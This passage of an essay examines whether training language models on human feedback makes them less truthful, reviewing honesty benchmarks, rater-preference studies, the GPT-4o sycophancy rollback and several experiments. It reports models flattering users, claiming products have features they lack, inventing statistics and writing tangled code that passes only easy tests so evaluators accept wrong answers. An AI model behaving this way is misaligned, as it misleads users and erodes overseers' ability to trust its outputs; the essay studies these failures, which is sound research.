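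A model also has to represent many things it doesn't endorse. To write a convincing flat-earther, it must keep track of what a flat-earther would say, so finding a claim in its activations doesn't establish that the model believes it. Researchers can learn more by changing the activations and checking whether the answers change too. *The MASK Benchmark* describes such an experiment on two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The researchers measured how activations differed between prompts for honesty and prompts for dishonesty, then trained each model to shift its activations in the honest direction. Honesty rose by 6.6 points in the smaller version and 13.1 in the larger. Adding an instruction to be honest raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points, so changing the activations had no consistent advantage over changing the prompt.

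A critic with only a ChatGPT account can't run this test, because probes need the model's activations and OpenAI does not release them for its leading models. OpenAI could run the test itself or let an outside evaluator do so.

### An index of indifference

MASK looks for statements that contradict a belief. The bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense has a different fault, which is that belief makes no difference to what he says. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure this with the Bullshit Index:

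index = 1 − |r|.

The correlation r compares p, the probability the model privately gives to a statement, with y, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Writing q for the share of statements it asserts, and s for the standard deviation of its beliefs,

r = (average p when it says yes − average p when it says no) × √(q(1 − q)) / s.

If a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.354. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the average probability is 0.85 for the statements it asserts and 0.15 for those it denies, so r is 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.354 = 0.99.

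| Claims about the four statements | r | Index | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 | Says what it believes |
| Yes, no, yes, no | 0.14 | 0.86 | Belief hardly matters |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 | Says the opposite of what it believes |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.65 | 0.35 | Mostly sincere, with one overclaim |

The honest model and the perfect liar get the same index because a liar has to keep track of the truth to invert it. Liang and colleagues therefore also check the sign of r, since a reader using the index alone could mistake a systematic liar for an honest speaker.

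The index can't be calculated for a model that says yes to everything, because its claims never vary and r is undefined, even though such a model is about as indifferent to truth as possible. If a model says yes to nearly everything, r depends on a few exceptions. By design, the index also doesn't measure whether the model's beliefs are correct, so a model that sincerely repeats a myth should get a low score on the index but a bad one on TruthfulQA.

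As with MASK, the result is only as accurate as the estimate of the model's belief. Liang and colleagues ask the model a multiple-choice question and use the probability it assigns to the first token of its answer. This probability is more informative than a yes or no, but it is still a response, so training could distort it as it distorts ordinary conversation.

A second measure covers language that misleads without being false. A judge model checks answers for empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with true statements). In two studies with 1,500 participants in total, people barely agreed on which answers contained these faults. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge matched the majority view 70 to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of people agreed. It is therefore fairly dependable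 on blatant cases but much less so on borderline ones. Phrases like "many experts say" are particularly hard to score in politics, where they might be evasive or might accurately report that experts disagree.

### When agreement is a fault

One simple way to test for sycophancy is to ask a model a factual question, ask it again with the user's opinion attached, and count how often the answer moves towards that opinion. Other tests measure only how often the model agrees with the user, which can be badly misleading because users are often right.

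Suppose 100 users each make a claim and 60 of them are correct. One model agrees with those 60 and corrects the other 40. A second model ignores the facts and agrees with 60% of each group. Both models agree with 60 users, but the second endorses 24 of the 40 mistaken claims and disputes 24 of the 60 correct ones. A developer who penalised every agreement to reduce sycophancy would make the first model worse.

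*From Preference Data to Personalization* builds a test called SycoDrift around this distinction. It has 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to get a model to agree. The messages vary in subject, stakes, how open the user seems to disagreement, and tactic, such as flattery, hostility or a claim to authority. Each is labelled in advance for whether the user's claim is sound.

The grader, itself a language model, first gives the claim one of seven labels, which include valid, invalid, unsupported and contested. Religious or value-based claims have their own label, so the grader doesn't have to mark a moral opinion true or false. The grader then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). One step is omission, for replies that leave out a problem with the claim but don't endorse it. If the claim needed correcting and the reply didn't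 challenge it, the grader records inappropriate agreement.

SycoDrift's grader matched the majority of three human judges on 275 of 299 examples, or 92%, and did about as well on 99 others. The labels for the users' tactics are less reliable. Two automated judges agreed that the intended tactic was the dominant one in only 23% of the messages they checked, so SycoDrift provides little evidence on whether flattery works better than hostility. It can still be used to compare the same messages under different conditions. In October 2026, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

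Scoring answers for validity requires someone to decide which claims are valid. This is easy for arithmetic but much harder for claims about immigration and wages, where labelling a claim "contested" instead of "invalid" can turn a failure into a pass. A language model judge trained on similar feedback may accept as true the falsehood that the test is supposed to find. Its agreement with human judges gives limited reassurance, since they may believe the same falsehood.

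### A model that would pass most of these tests

A hypothetical model knows a great deal, admits when it is unsure, and changes the subject when a customer wants it to lie. Its one flaw, left by training, is that it gives everyone the same acceptable falsehood about each of 20 politically sensitive facts. It does this even in multiple-choice questions, although its activations still distinguish the true answer from the false one.

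| Measure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true answers | Excellent | Few of the 817 questions, if any, touch the 20 facts |
| SimpleQA and calibration error | Good | It declines when unsure, and the 20 errors vanish in the average |
| MASK, lies | Almost none | Evasions aren't lies, and the falsehoods look like beliefs |
| MASK, explicitly honest answers | Poor | It often dodges under pressure |
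| Bullshit Index | Close to 0 | Its multiple-choice answers match its claims |
| Sycophancy | Low | It tells everyone the same thing |
| Belief probe on the 20 facts | Poor | It asserts statements that the probe marks as false |

This is roughly the model Musk describes, and a company could accurately report impressive scores for it. A tester without access to its activations would have to deliberately choose the sensitive facts, then use Smolin and Wilder's method to check the model's answers against its bets and decisions, to detect such a model.

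## Whether the people giving feedback prefer agreement to truth

Training a model on human approval teaches it falsehoods only if the people giving feedback approve of them. OpenAI keeps its human preference comparisons private, but other developers have published similar data, and researchers have run experiments on people and reward models.

### What predicts a rater's choice

Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the best-known evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that all of them adjusted their answers to suit the user. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time when users questioned its correct answers.

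To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was friendlier, more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the formula

P(first answer preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if the first answer has more of a feature, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight raters seem to give that feature when everything else is equal.

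The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and was otherwise equal, would be chosen at most about 56% of the time. When the user is mistaken, a truthful answer disagrees with the user, and the rater's choice may depend on something else, such as which answer sounds more authoritative.

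### Well-argued falsehoods

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and prepared three replies to each. The first was a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me". The second corrected the user and explained why, and the third argued persuasively that the user was right.

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

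The 95% figure is less damning than it sounds, because a bare correction is a poor answer that teaches the user nothing. The researchers also gave the falsehoods an advantage by generating 4,096 agreeing answers to each misconception and keeping the one that another reward model scored highest. The 45% figure is therefore for unusually well-written falsehoods, and ordinary ones would probably win less often. But reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring answers, so a model under strong optimisation pressure might find similar falsehoods.

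Five crowdworkers without internet access then chose between the persuasive falsehood and the explained correction in each pair. They mostly chose the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had written the messages, so the false answers were not flattering them. Many of their mistakes probably happened because they could not tell which answer was true.

Collecting more votes would not always fix this. If each rater independently picks the falsehood 30% of the time, a majority of five will pick it only 16% of the time, but if each picks it 55% of the time, the majority will pick it 59% of the time.

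Sharma and colleagues also tested how well the Claude 2 reward model could pick out truthful answers from a model that they had told to be sycophantic. They generated 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions and had the reward model choose the best. Its choice was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer if there was one. The reward model did better when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation, so it could distinguish true answers from false ones better than its ordinary scores suggested.

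In 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran a broader test on several public reward models. They used factual questions in which a user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged the first answer.

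To check whether these gaps mattered, they had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction, as their theory of amplification predicts.

These reward models still favoured the truth more often than not. The measurement treats a tiny gap in reward scores the same as a huge one, and it uses an even split of agreeing and correcting answers, which may be far from the mix a chatbot would write. It therefore identifies the questions on which training could teach a falsehood, but does not estimate how often a chatbot would give one.

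### When the user is right

Some of the agreement that raters reward is deserved. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta allowed for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026) by using the AI grader from their SycoDrift test, which considers whether the user's claim is sound. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three sets of human comparisons. The "gap" is how often the preferred answer was more agreeable minus how often it was less agreeable.

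| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers, judging as if they had written the request | Visitors to a website that compares chatbots | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
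| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

The two answers were most often equally agreeable. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The 59% figure is close to the 62% in the earlier worked example, but that example concerned false beliefs, while these averages include many users who were right. In all three datasets, the lean towards agreement was appropriately larger than average for valid factual claims.

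The last row, which covers moral judgements and accounts of other people that the grader considered wrong, matters more for the dispute. In one moral case that Meta's researchers used to test the grader, a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould plans to ruin the landlord's ratings with reviews from several accounts. An answer can appropriately sympathise with the tenant but should not endorse the fake reviews. When the user was wrong, visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

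Bhattacharjee and colleagues report gaps only for groups of more than 100 comparisons. A group near that minimum would have a standard error of roughly 5 to 7 points, so the −2.3 gap may reflect no preference, but chance is unlikely to explain the +23.4 gap.

Raters leaned more towards agreement when the user seemed unwilling to hear criticism. When the possible harm from a mistake went from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. It is hard to explain these opposite changes by a single human taste for flattery.

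Meta's researchers conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. Meta has some interest in that conclusion because it trains chatbots on human feedback, but two other AI graders gave results in the same direction for each dataset. The researchers also note that even sound ratings could teach a model a general habit of agreeing.

### Judging answers about oneself

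People have more reason to prefer agreement when the question is whether they behaved well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person in a dispute whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong, but the researchers did not tell them about that judgment. They then read a reply that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

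Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. In the live conversations, participants rated the sycophantic answers about half a point higher in quality on a seven-point scale.

After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" in the conflict than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the study, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. Even so, participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as objective, fair or honest.

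Each participant saw only one kind of answer, so the ratings are more like the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT than the side-by-side comparisons in the Meta study. There was no neutral answer, so some people may have disliked being criticised rather than liked being flattered. No factual record can settle a quarrel between friends, so Cheng and colleagues used the consensus on a Reddit forum to decide who was in the wrong. They got similar results when crowdworkers judged the posts instead.

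*ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, suggests that people may want kindness more than agreement. It compares preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three public datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language. But they were no more likely to accept the assumptions behind the user's question, which is the comparison most relevant to truth.

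### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from what each counts as agreeing with the user. Suppose a user writes, "I warned my sister that vaccines cause autism and now she won't speak to me. Was I wrong?" The chatbot replies, "You were right to raise a worry with someone you love, and it's natural to feel hurt. But vaccines don't cause autism."

| Measure | How it would probably count this reply |
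|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | A correction |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | A challenge to a false claim, so not inappropriate agreement |
| *ELEPHANT*, emotional validation | Sycophantic |
| *ELEPHANT*, acceptance of the user's assumptions | Not sycophantic |
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirms what the user did |

If raters choose a warm, truthful reply over a colder one, a researcher could report that they prefer sycophancy or that they prefer the truth. Measures based on false claims are the most relevant to the accusation that OpenAI trains its models to lie, and they support it the least. People usually choose a correction if it comes with an explanation they can follow.

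Who judges the answers explains some of the remaining differences between the results. The strongest preferences for agreement come from people with something at stake, such as Cheng and colleagues' participants and the visitors to Chatbot Arena who had made a mistaken moral claim. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers had nothing at stake and still chose some falsehoods, probably because they could not check them. A company could reduce the bias from personal stakes by asking strangers to rate the answers, but it would need experts or better tools to catch more of the falsehoods.

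None of these studies tests for the preference that Musk alleges. A rater who rewarded the same politically acceptable falsehood whoever the user was would look unbiased in all of them, because the falsehood would please some users and annoy others. Researchers could look for this preference by sorting the comparisons by political content.

Even if raters favor agreement, their ratings also may not be the main source of a model's sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. On three sycophancy tests, the models trained only to imitate example answers already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Judging by the models' activations, the preferred answers did look more sycophantic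 than the rejected ones in all three cases, but the imitation data contained far more examples and included the most sycophantic datasets.

This is a serious objection to blaming the raters, but it has a gap, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Larger models wrote many of the examples that the small models imitated, and companies had already trained those larger models on preferences, so raters' tastes could have reached the small models through the examples. The study is also not a clean test of what human raters do, because AI models made most of the choices in the preference data for at least one of the three, Tülu 3.

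### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that gave users' approval more influence over ChatGPT, and had to reverse it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

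OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

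A new reward can make a model agree with mistaken users more often, even when the main reward favours correcting them. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores agreement 1 higher than corrections, and the company trains on a weighted average of the two. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, corrections score 0.2 higher overall. If they have 50%, agreement scores 0.25 higher. At an optimisation pressure of β = 4, a model that agreed with mistaken users 30% of the time before training would agree 16% of the time in the first case and 54% in the second. These numbers are illustrative, and OpenAI has not published the real ones.

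OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. None of them checked for sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The general tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well.

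Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. The company put users' approval ahead of these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

This is the best evidence about OpenAI's own training, because the company identified user approval as a likely cause. It is still weak evidence about how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data mattered, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, made several changes at once and released no measurements of each one's effect.

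The episode supports the researchers' complaint much better than Musk's. Pressure from ordinary users pushed the model towards whatever each of them already felt. The people who sensed a problem were company insiders, whose judgement Musk distrusts.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release, even when users like the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when users tire of flattery or regret decisions it led them to make, but it would help less when they never discover that a comforting claim is false.

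### Who the raters are

Many others have since done the work of the 40 or so contractors who trained InstructGPT. OpenAI used to get much of this work from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. By 2025, according to an unnamed source in Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), it was relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor, which recruits experts. Scale had also started to hire better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. A nurse is more likely than a general crowdworker to notice a persuasive falsehood about a drug, so this change should reduce mistakes that come from ignorance. It is less clear that expertise stops people from preferring flattering answers.

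Cox (2026) uses leaked documents to describe one of the current projects in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations with the usernames removed. They summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible answers. According to one of their guides, answers should be helpful and accurate, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic.

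These contractors judge answers to other people's questions. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about independent raters is right, the contractors' ratings should be less biased than the thumbs data, which comes from the users themselves. But the contractors sometimes also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which could help them judge what the user needs or tempt them to reward what the user would like to hear.

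Some raters use AI to do the judging for them. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that suppliers removed several contractors from OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. Some of these projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to one internal document. A contractor said that supervisors catch people using AI "all the time". The rules forbid it, and Mercor said that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken them. But supervisors are not allowed to use detection software, which one guide calls unreliable, so they look for signs such as repeated words and suspiciously fast work. Nobody outside these companies knows how many cases supervisors miss.

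Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. This matters less than it might seem. Suppose careful raters would prefer a true answer 62% of the time. That falls to about 60% if a fifth of all raters choose at random, or if a tenth deliberately reverse their choices. Either behavior weakens any reward for flattery as well as the reward for truth.

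Raters who secretly use AI could do more harm, because their errors may all be biased in the same direction. If thousands of contractors consult a few popular chatbots, and those chatbots are biased towards agreement or a particular political view, many of the ratings will share that bias. OpenAI would then be training its next model partly on the habits of existing models, despite paying for human judgement.

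## What happens to truthfulness when a model is trained on human feedback

Researchers can test whether training on raters' preferences makes a model more or less truthful by asking it the same questions before and after the training. This is a more direct test than examining the preferences, which can't answer the question on their own. So far, truthfulness has increased in some tests and decreased in others.

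### Where truthfulness improved

Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks that supply a text, such as summarising an article, GPT-3 invented information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. Raters are well placed to catch this kind of falsehood because they can check the output against the source.

TruthfulQA's questions are about popular myths, and a rater often has only general knowledge to judge the answers by. InstructGPT's gain on them was the "small but significant" one mentioned earlier, and it was a couple of percentage points smaller on the questions that Lin and colleagues had not selected for fooling GPT-3. The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The largest had 175 billion. A small model may learn to sound helpful without having enough information to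 correct a myth, though that is a guess.

Part of the gain came from following instructions better. When the researchers told the models to answer "I have no comment" unless they were certain, InstructGPT tended to do so, while GPT-3 more often stated a falsehood with confidence. All these figures compare GPT-3 with the finished InstructGPT, so they combine the effects of imitating good answers and of RLHF.

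OpenAI had designed an earlier system, WebGPT, so that raters could check its answers. It was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, collected quotations and wrote answers with references. Nakano and colleagues trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations and collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers. The raters saw the quotations behind each answer, so they didn't have to research every question themselves.

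The best version of WebGPT gave true answers to 75% of TruthfulQA's questions, and answers that were both true and informative to 54%. Both figures were well below those of a person with internet access. All three sizes of WebGPT beat every GPT-3 model on both measures and, unlike with GPT-3, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose with model size.

This is good evidence for human feedback but poor evidence for reinforcement learning, because the best version didn't use any. It wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers 68% of the time to those of the version trained only to imitate people. A version with reinforcement learning won the same comparison only 58% of the time. WebGPT could also look things up, which GPT-3 could not. People scored WebGPT's answers, while software scored GPT-3's. To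 suit the test, the researchers cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens (words or parts of words). This left about 3% of them empty, and empty answers count as true.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the most striking gain. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at picking the true answer in TruthfulQA, but after RLHF it was far better. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, for example, it chose "Yes, you can" over the proverb. But it still chose Presley instead of Perkins when asked for the surname of a guitarist called Elvis whose father was an actor.

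Comparing a base model with its own trained version isolates the effect of training better than WebGPT's comparison does. But OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, which had been public since 2021. If the data contained some of them, GPT-4 might have learned the answers instead of learning to reject myths in general.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports the opposite result on the same test. It tested several models before and after training with two preference algorithms, using questions with four or five options. Every model got worse, and accuracy fell by 25% on average, although a caption in the paper describes the decline as slight. Most of the decline came from the imitation stage, before any training on preferences. A multiple-choice score can also drop because a model has become worse at choosing from a list, so I would give this result less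 weight than one based on answers the models wrote themselves.

### The same marks with worse calibration

OpenAI also wrote in the GPT-4 Technical Report that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The base model had been very well calibrated on a sample of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

Training on human feedback barely changed GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The base model averaged 73.7% across a set of school and professional exams, and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%.

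The formula for the trained model suggests how calibration can fall while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a base model gives answer A a 60% chance and answer B a 40% chance, and A is right in 60% of such cases. Suppose also that the raters know no more than the model and prefer A 60% of the time. The gap in reward is then log(0.6 / 0.4), so training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 to the power β. At β = 2, the odds go from 1.5 to 1.5³, or about 3.4, so the trained model gives A a 77% chance, although A is still right 60% of the time.

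The model still ranks A first, so it gets just as many questions right. But it now gives a 77% chance to answers that are right 60% of the time. This can happen even if raters don't prefer confident answers, because training exaggerates any preference they have. Other explanations are possible, and ChatGPT users see words instead of these probabilities. Still, a company that wants its model to express uncertainty would start with worse information about when the model is likely to be wrong.

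### Customers who want good news

Truthfulness falls most in experiments where the truth disappoints someone. Liang and colleagues tested language models as sales assistants in a virtual shop. A user who can see only the prices asks for a product with some feature, such as 5G support. The assistant has a table of information about three products. In 1,200 scenarios the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, in another 1,200 it showed that the product lacked it, and in the last 1,200 it had no entry for that feature.

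They compared Llama-3-8b, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, before and after training it for the user's immediate satisfaction.

| What the table said | Claimed the product had the feature | Described the table accurately |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 87.5% → 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

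The three versions were equally common, so these figures also show how reliable a "yes" was for a shopper. Before the training, the table supported the assistant's "yes" about 73% of the time. Afterwards it did so 39% of the time, only slightly above the 33% of cases in which the table listed the product as having the feature. Meanwhile, the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

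After training, the model could apparently still identify what the table showed. Its estimates stayed largely intact when Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the feature, but its claims followed those estimates much less closely. The Bullshit Index, which measures this disconnect on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.285. They describe the model as having become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it.

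Of the before-and-after results, this comes closest to training a model to lie. When the table shows that a phone lacks 5G and the model represents that as true, telling the shopper that the phone has 5G means saying something pleasing that the model represents as false. When the table has no entry, the claim is better described as indifference to truth. Both conclusions depend on the multiple-choice answers being a fair guide to what the model represents.

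The model also misled people with true statements, which is called paltering. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8% and unverified claims rose by 55.6%. Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of misleading language worsened shoppers' choices, and the harm from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale.

These numbers shouldn't be read as an estimate for ChatGPT. The training rewarded how satisfied shoppers felt before they found out whether the phone had 5G, in a setting where a false "yes" was an easy way to get a high rating. In a broader test, with 2,400 scenarios and 100 kinds of assistant, the four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked rose by only 8 to 10%. Of OpenAI's methods, the thumbs-up reward in the GPT-4o update resembles this experiment more closely than InstructGPT's paid comparisons do.

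### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

A model can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on people. In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. The models had about 7 billion parameters and had already learned both tasks by imitation.

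For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated raters fairly well. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between raters.

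They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after the training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in how often people judged answers correct | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
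| How often people judged wrongly | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. In the first column, people ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so they weren't being lazy.

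The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics and quotations, and stuck to one side of the argument. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people relied on quick tests, which the code often passed. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

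Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The most detailed criticism comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They had wanted to build on the experiment, and noticed that the trained reading model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. In the code, they found that the reward models never saw the passage, and that the model in training saw only the first few hundred tokens (fewer than 500) of passages that averaged about 5,000. They had GPT-4o judge whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 86 to 88% did not.

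Under those conditions the model had little chance to become more truthful. Even if it had answered perfectly whenever the text allowed and guessed otherwise, it would have been right only about 57% of the time. The reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it could still reward arguments that sounded good.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read a passage that long, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original experiment, it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original effect, which seems to depend also on the particular model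 or the wording of its instructions.

Chandna and colleagues published a reply from Wen and colleagues with one version of their critique. In it, Wen and colleagues said they had meant to simulate flawed supervision, because real raters with limited time can't read a long article to check every answer. They also pointed out that training software commonly cuts off long texts, although they agreed that the largest companies can probably afford to avoid it.

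I think the critics are right about the reading task. A rater in a hurry can still look up a quotation or skim a page, while this reward model had no access to the passage. The experiment shows what happens when the source of the reward can't check anything, which is more extreme than ordinary RLHF. But people did accept more wrong answers from these models, and the critics did not repeat that part of the study.

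The programming result has held up better. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. They question how strong the effect is when a company trains on paid raters' judgements in the usual way.

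Wen and colleagues also tested their programming model with a probe that had detected sabotage almost perfectly in a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own model, the probe did little better than chance. Perhaps the model didn't represent its faulty programs as faulty, in which case they were mistakes that training had made persuasive rather than lies. Or the probe, which was trained on questions about whether the model was a helpful AI, may have measured the wrong thing.

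### Why the results differ

What the raters could check explains much of the pattern.

| Experiment | What the source of the reward could check | Parameters | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, working from a text | The text | 1.3 to 175 billion | Invented content halved |
| WebGPT | Quotations from web pages | Up to 175 billion | More true answers than GPT-3 |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Two easy tests | About 7 billion | Wrong programs became more convincing |
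| Wen and colleagues, reading | Nothing but the argument | About 7 billion | Wrong answers became more convincing |
| Liang and colleagues, shop | The user's immediate satisfaction | 8 billion | False and unfounded claims multiplied |

OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first during training, yet the model made things up less, probably because a summary with invented details is unhelpful to somebody who has the article. Where raters have no source to check, as in the earlier example of the food supplement studies, the same instruction could lead the model to make things up more.

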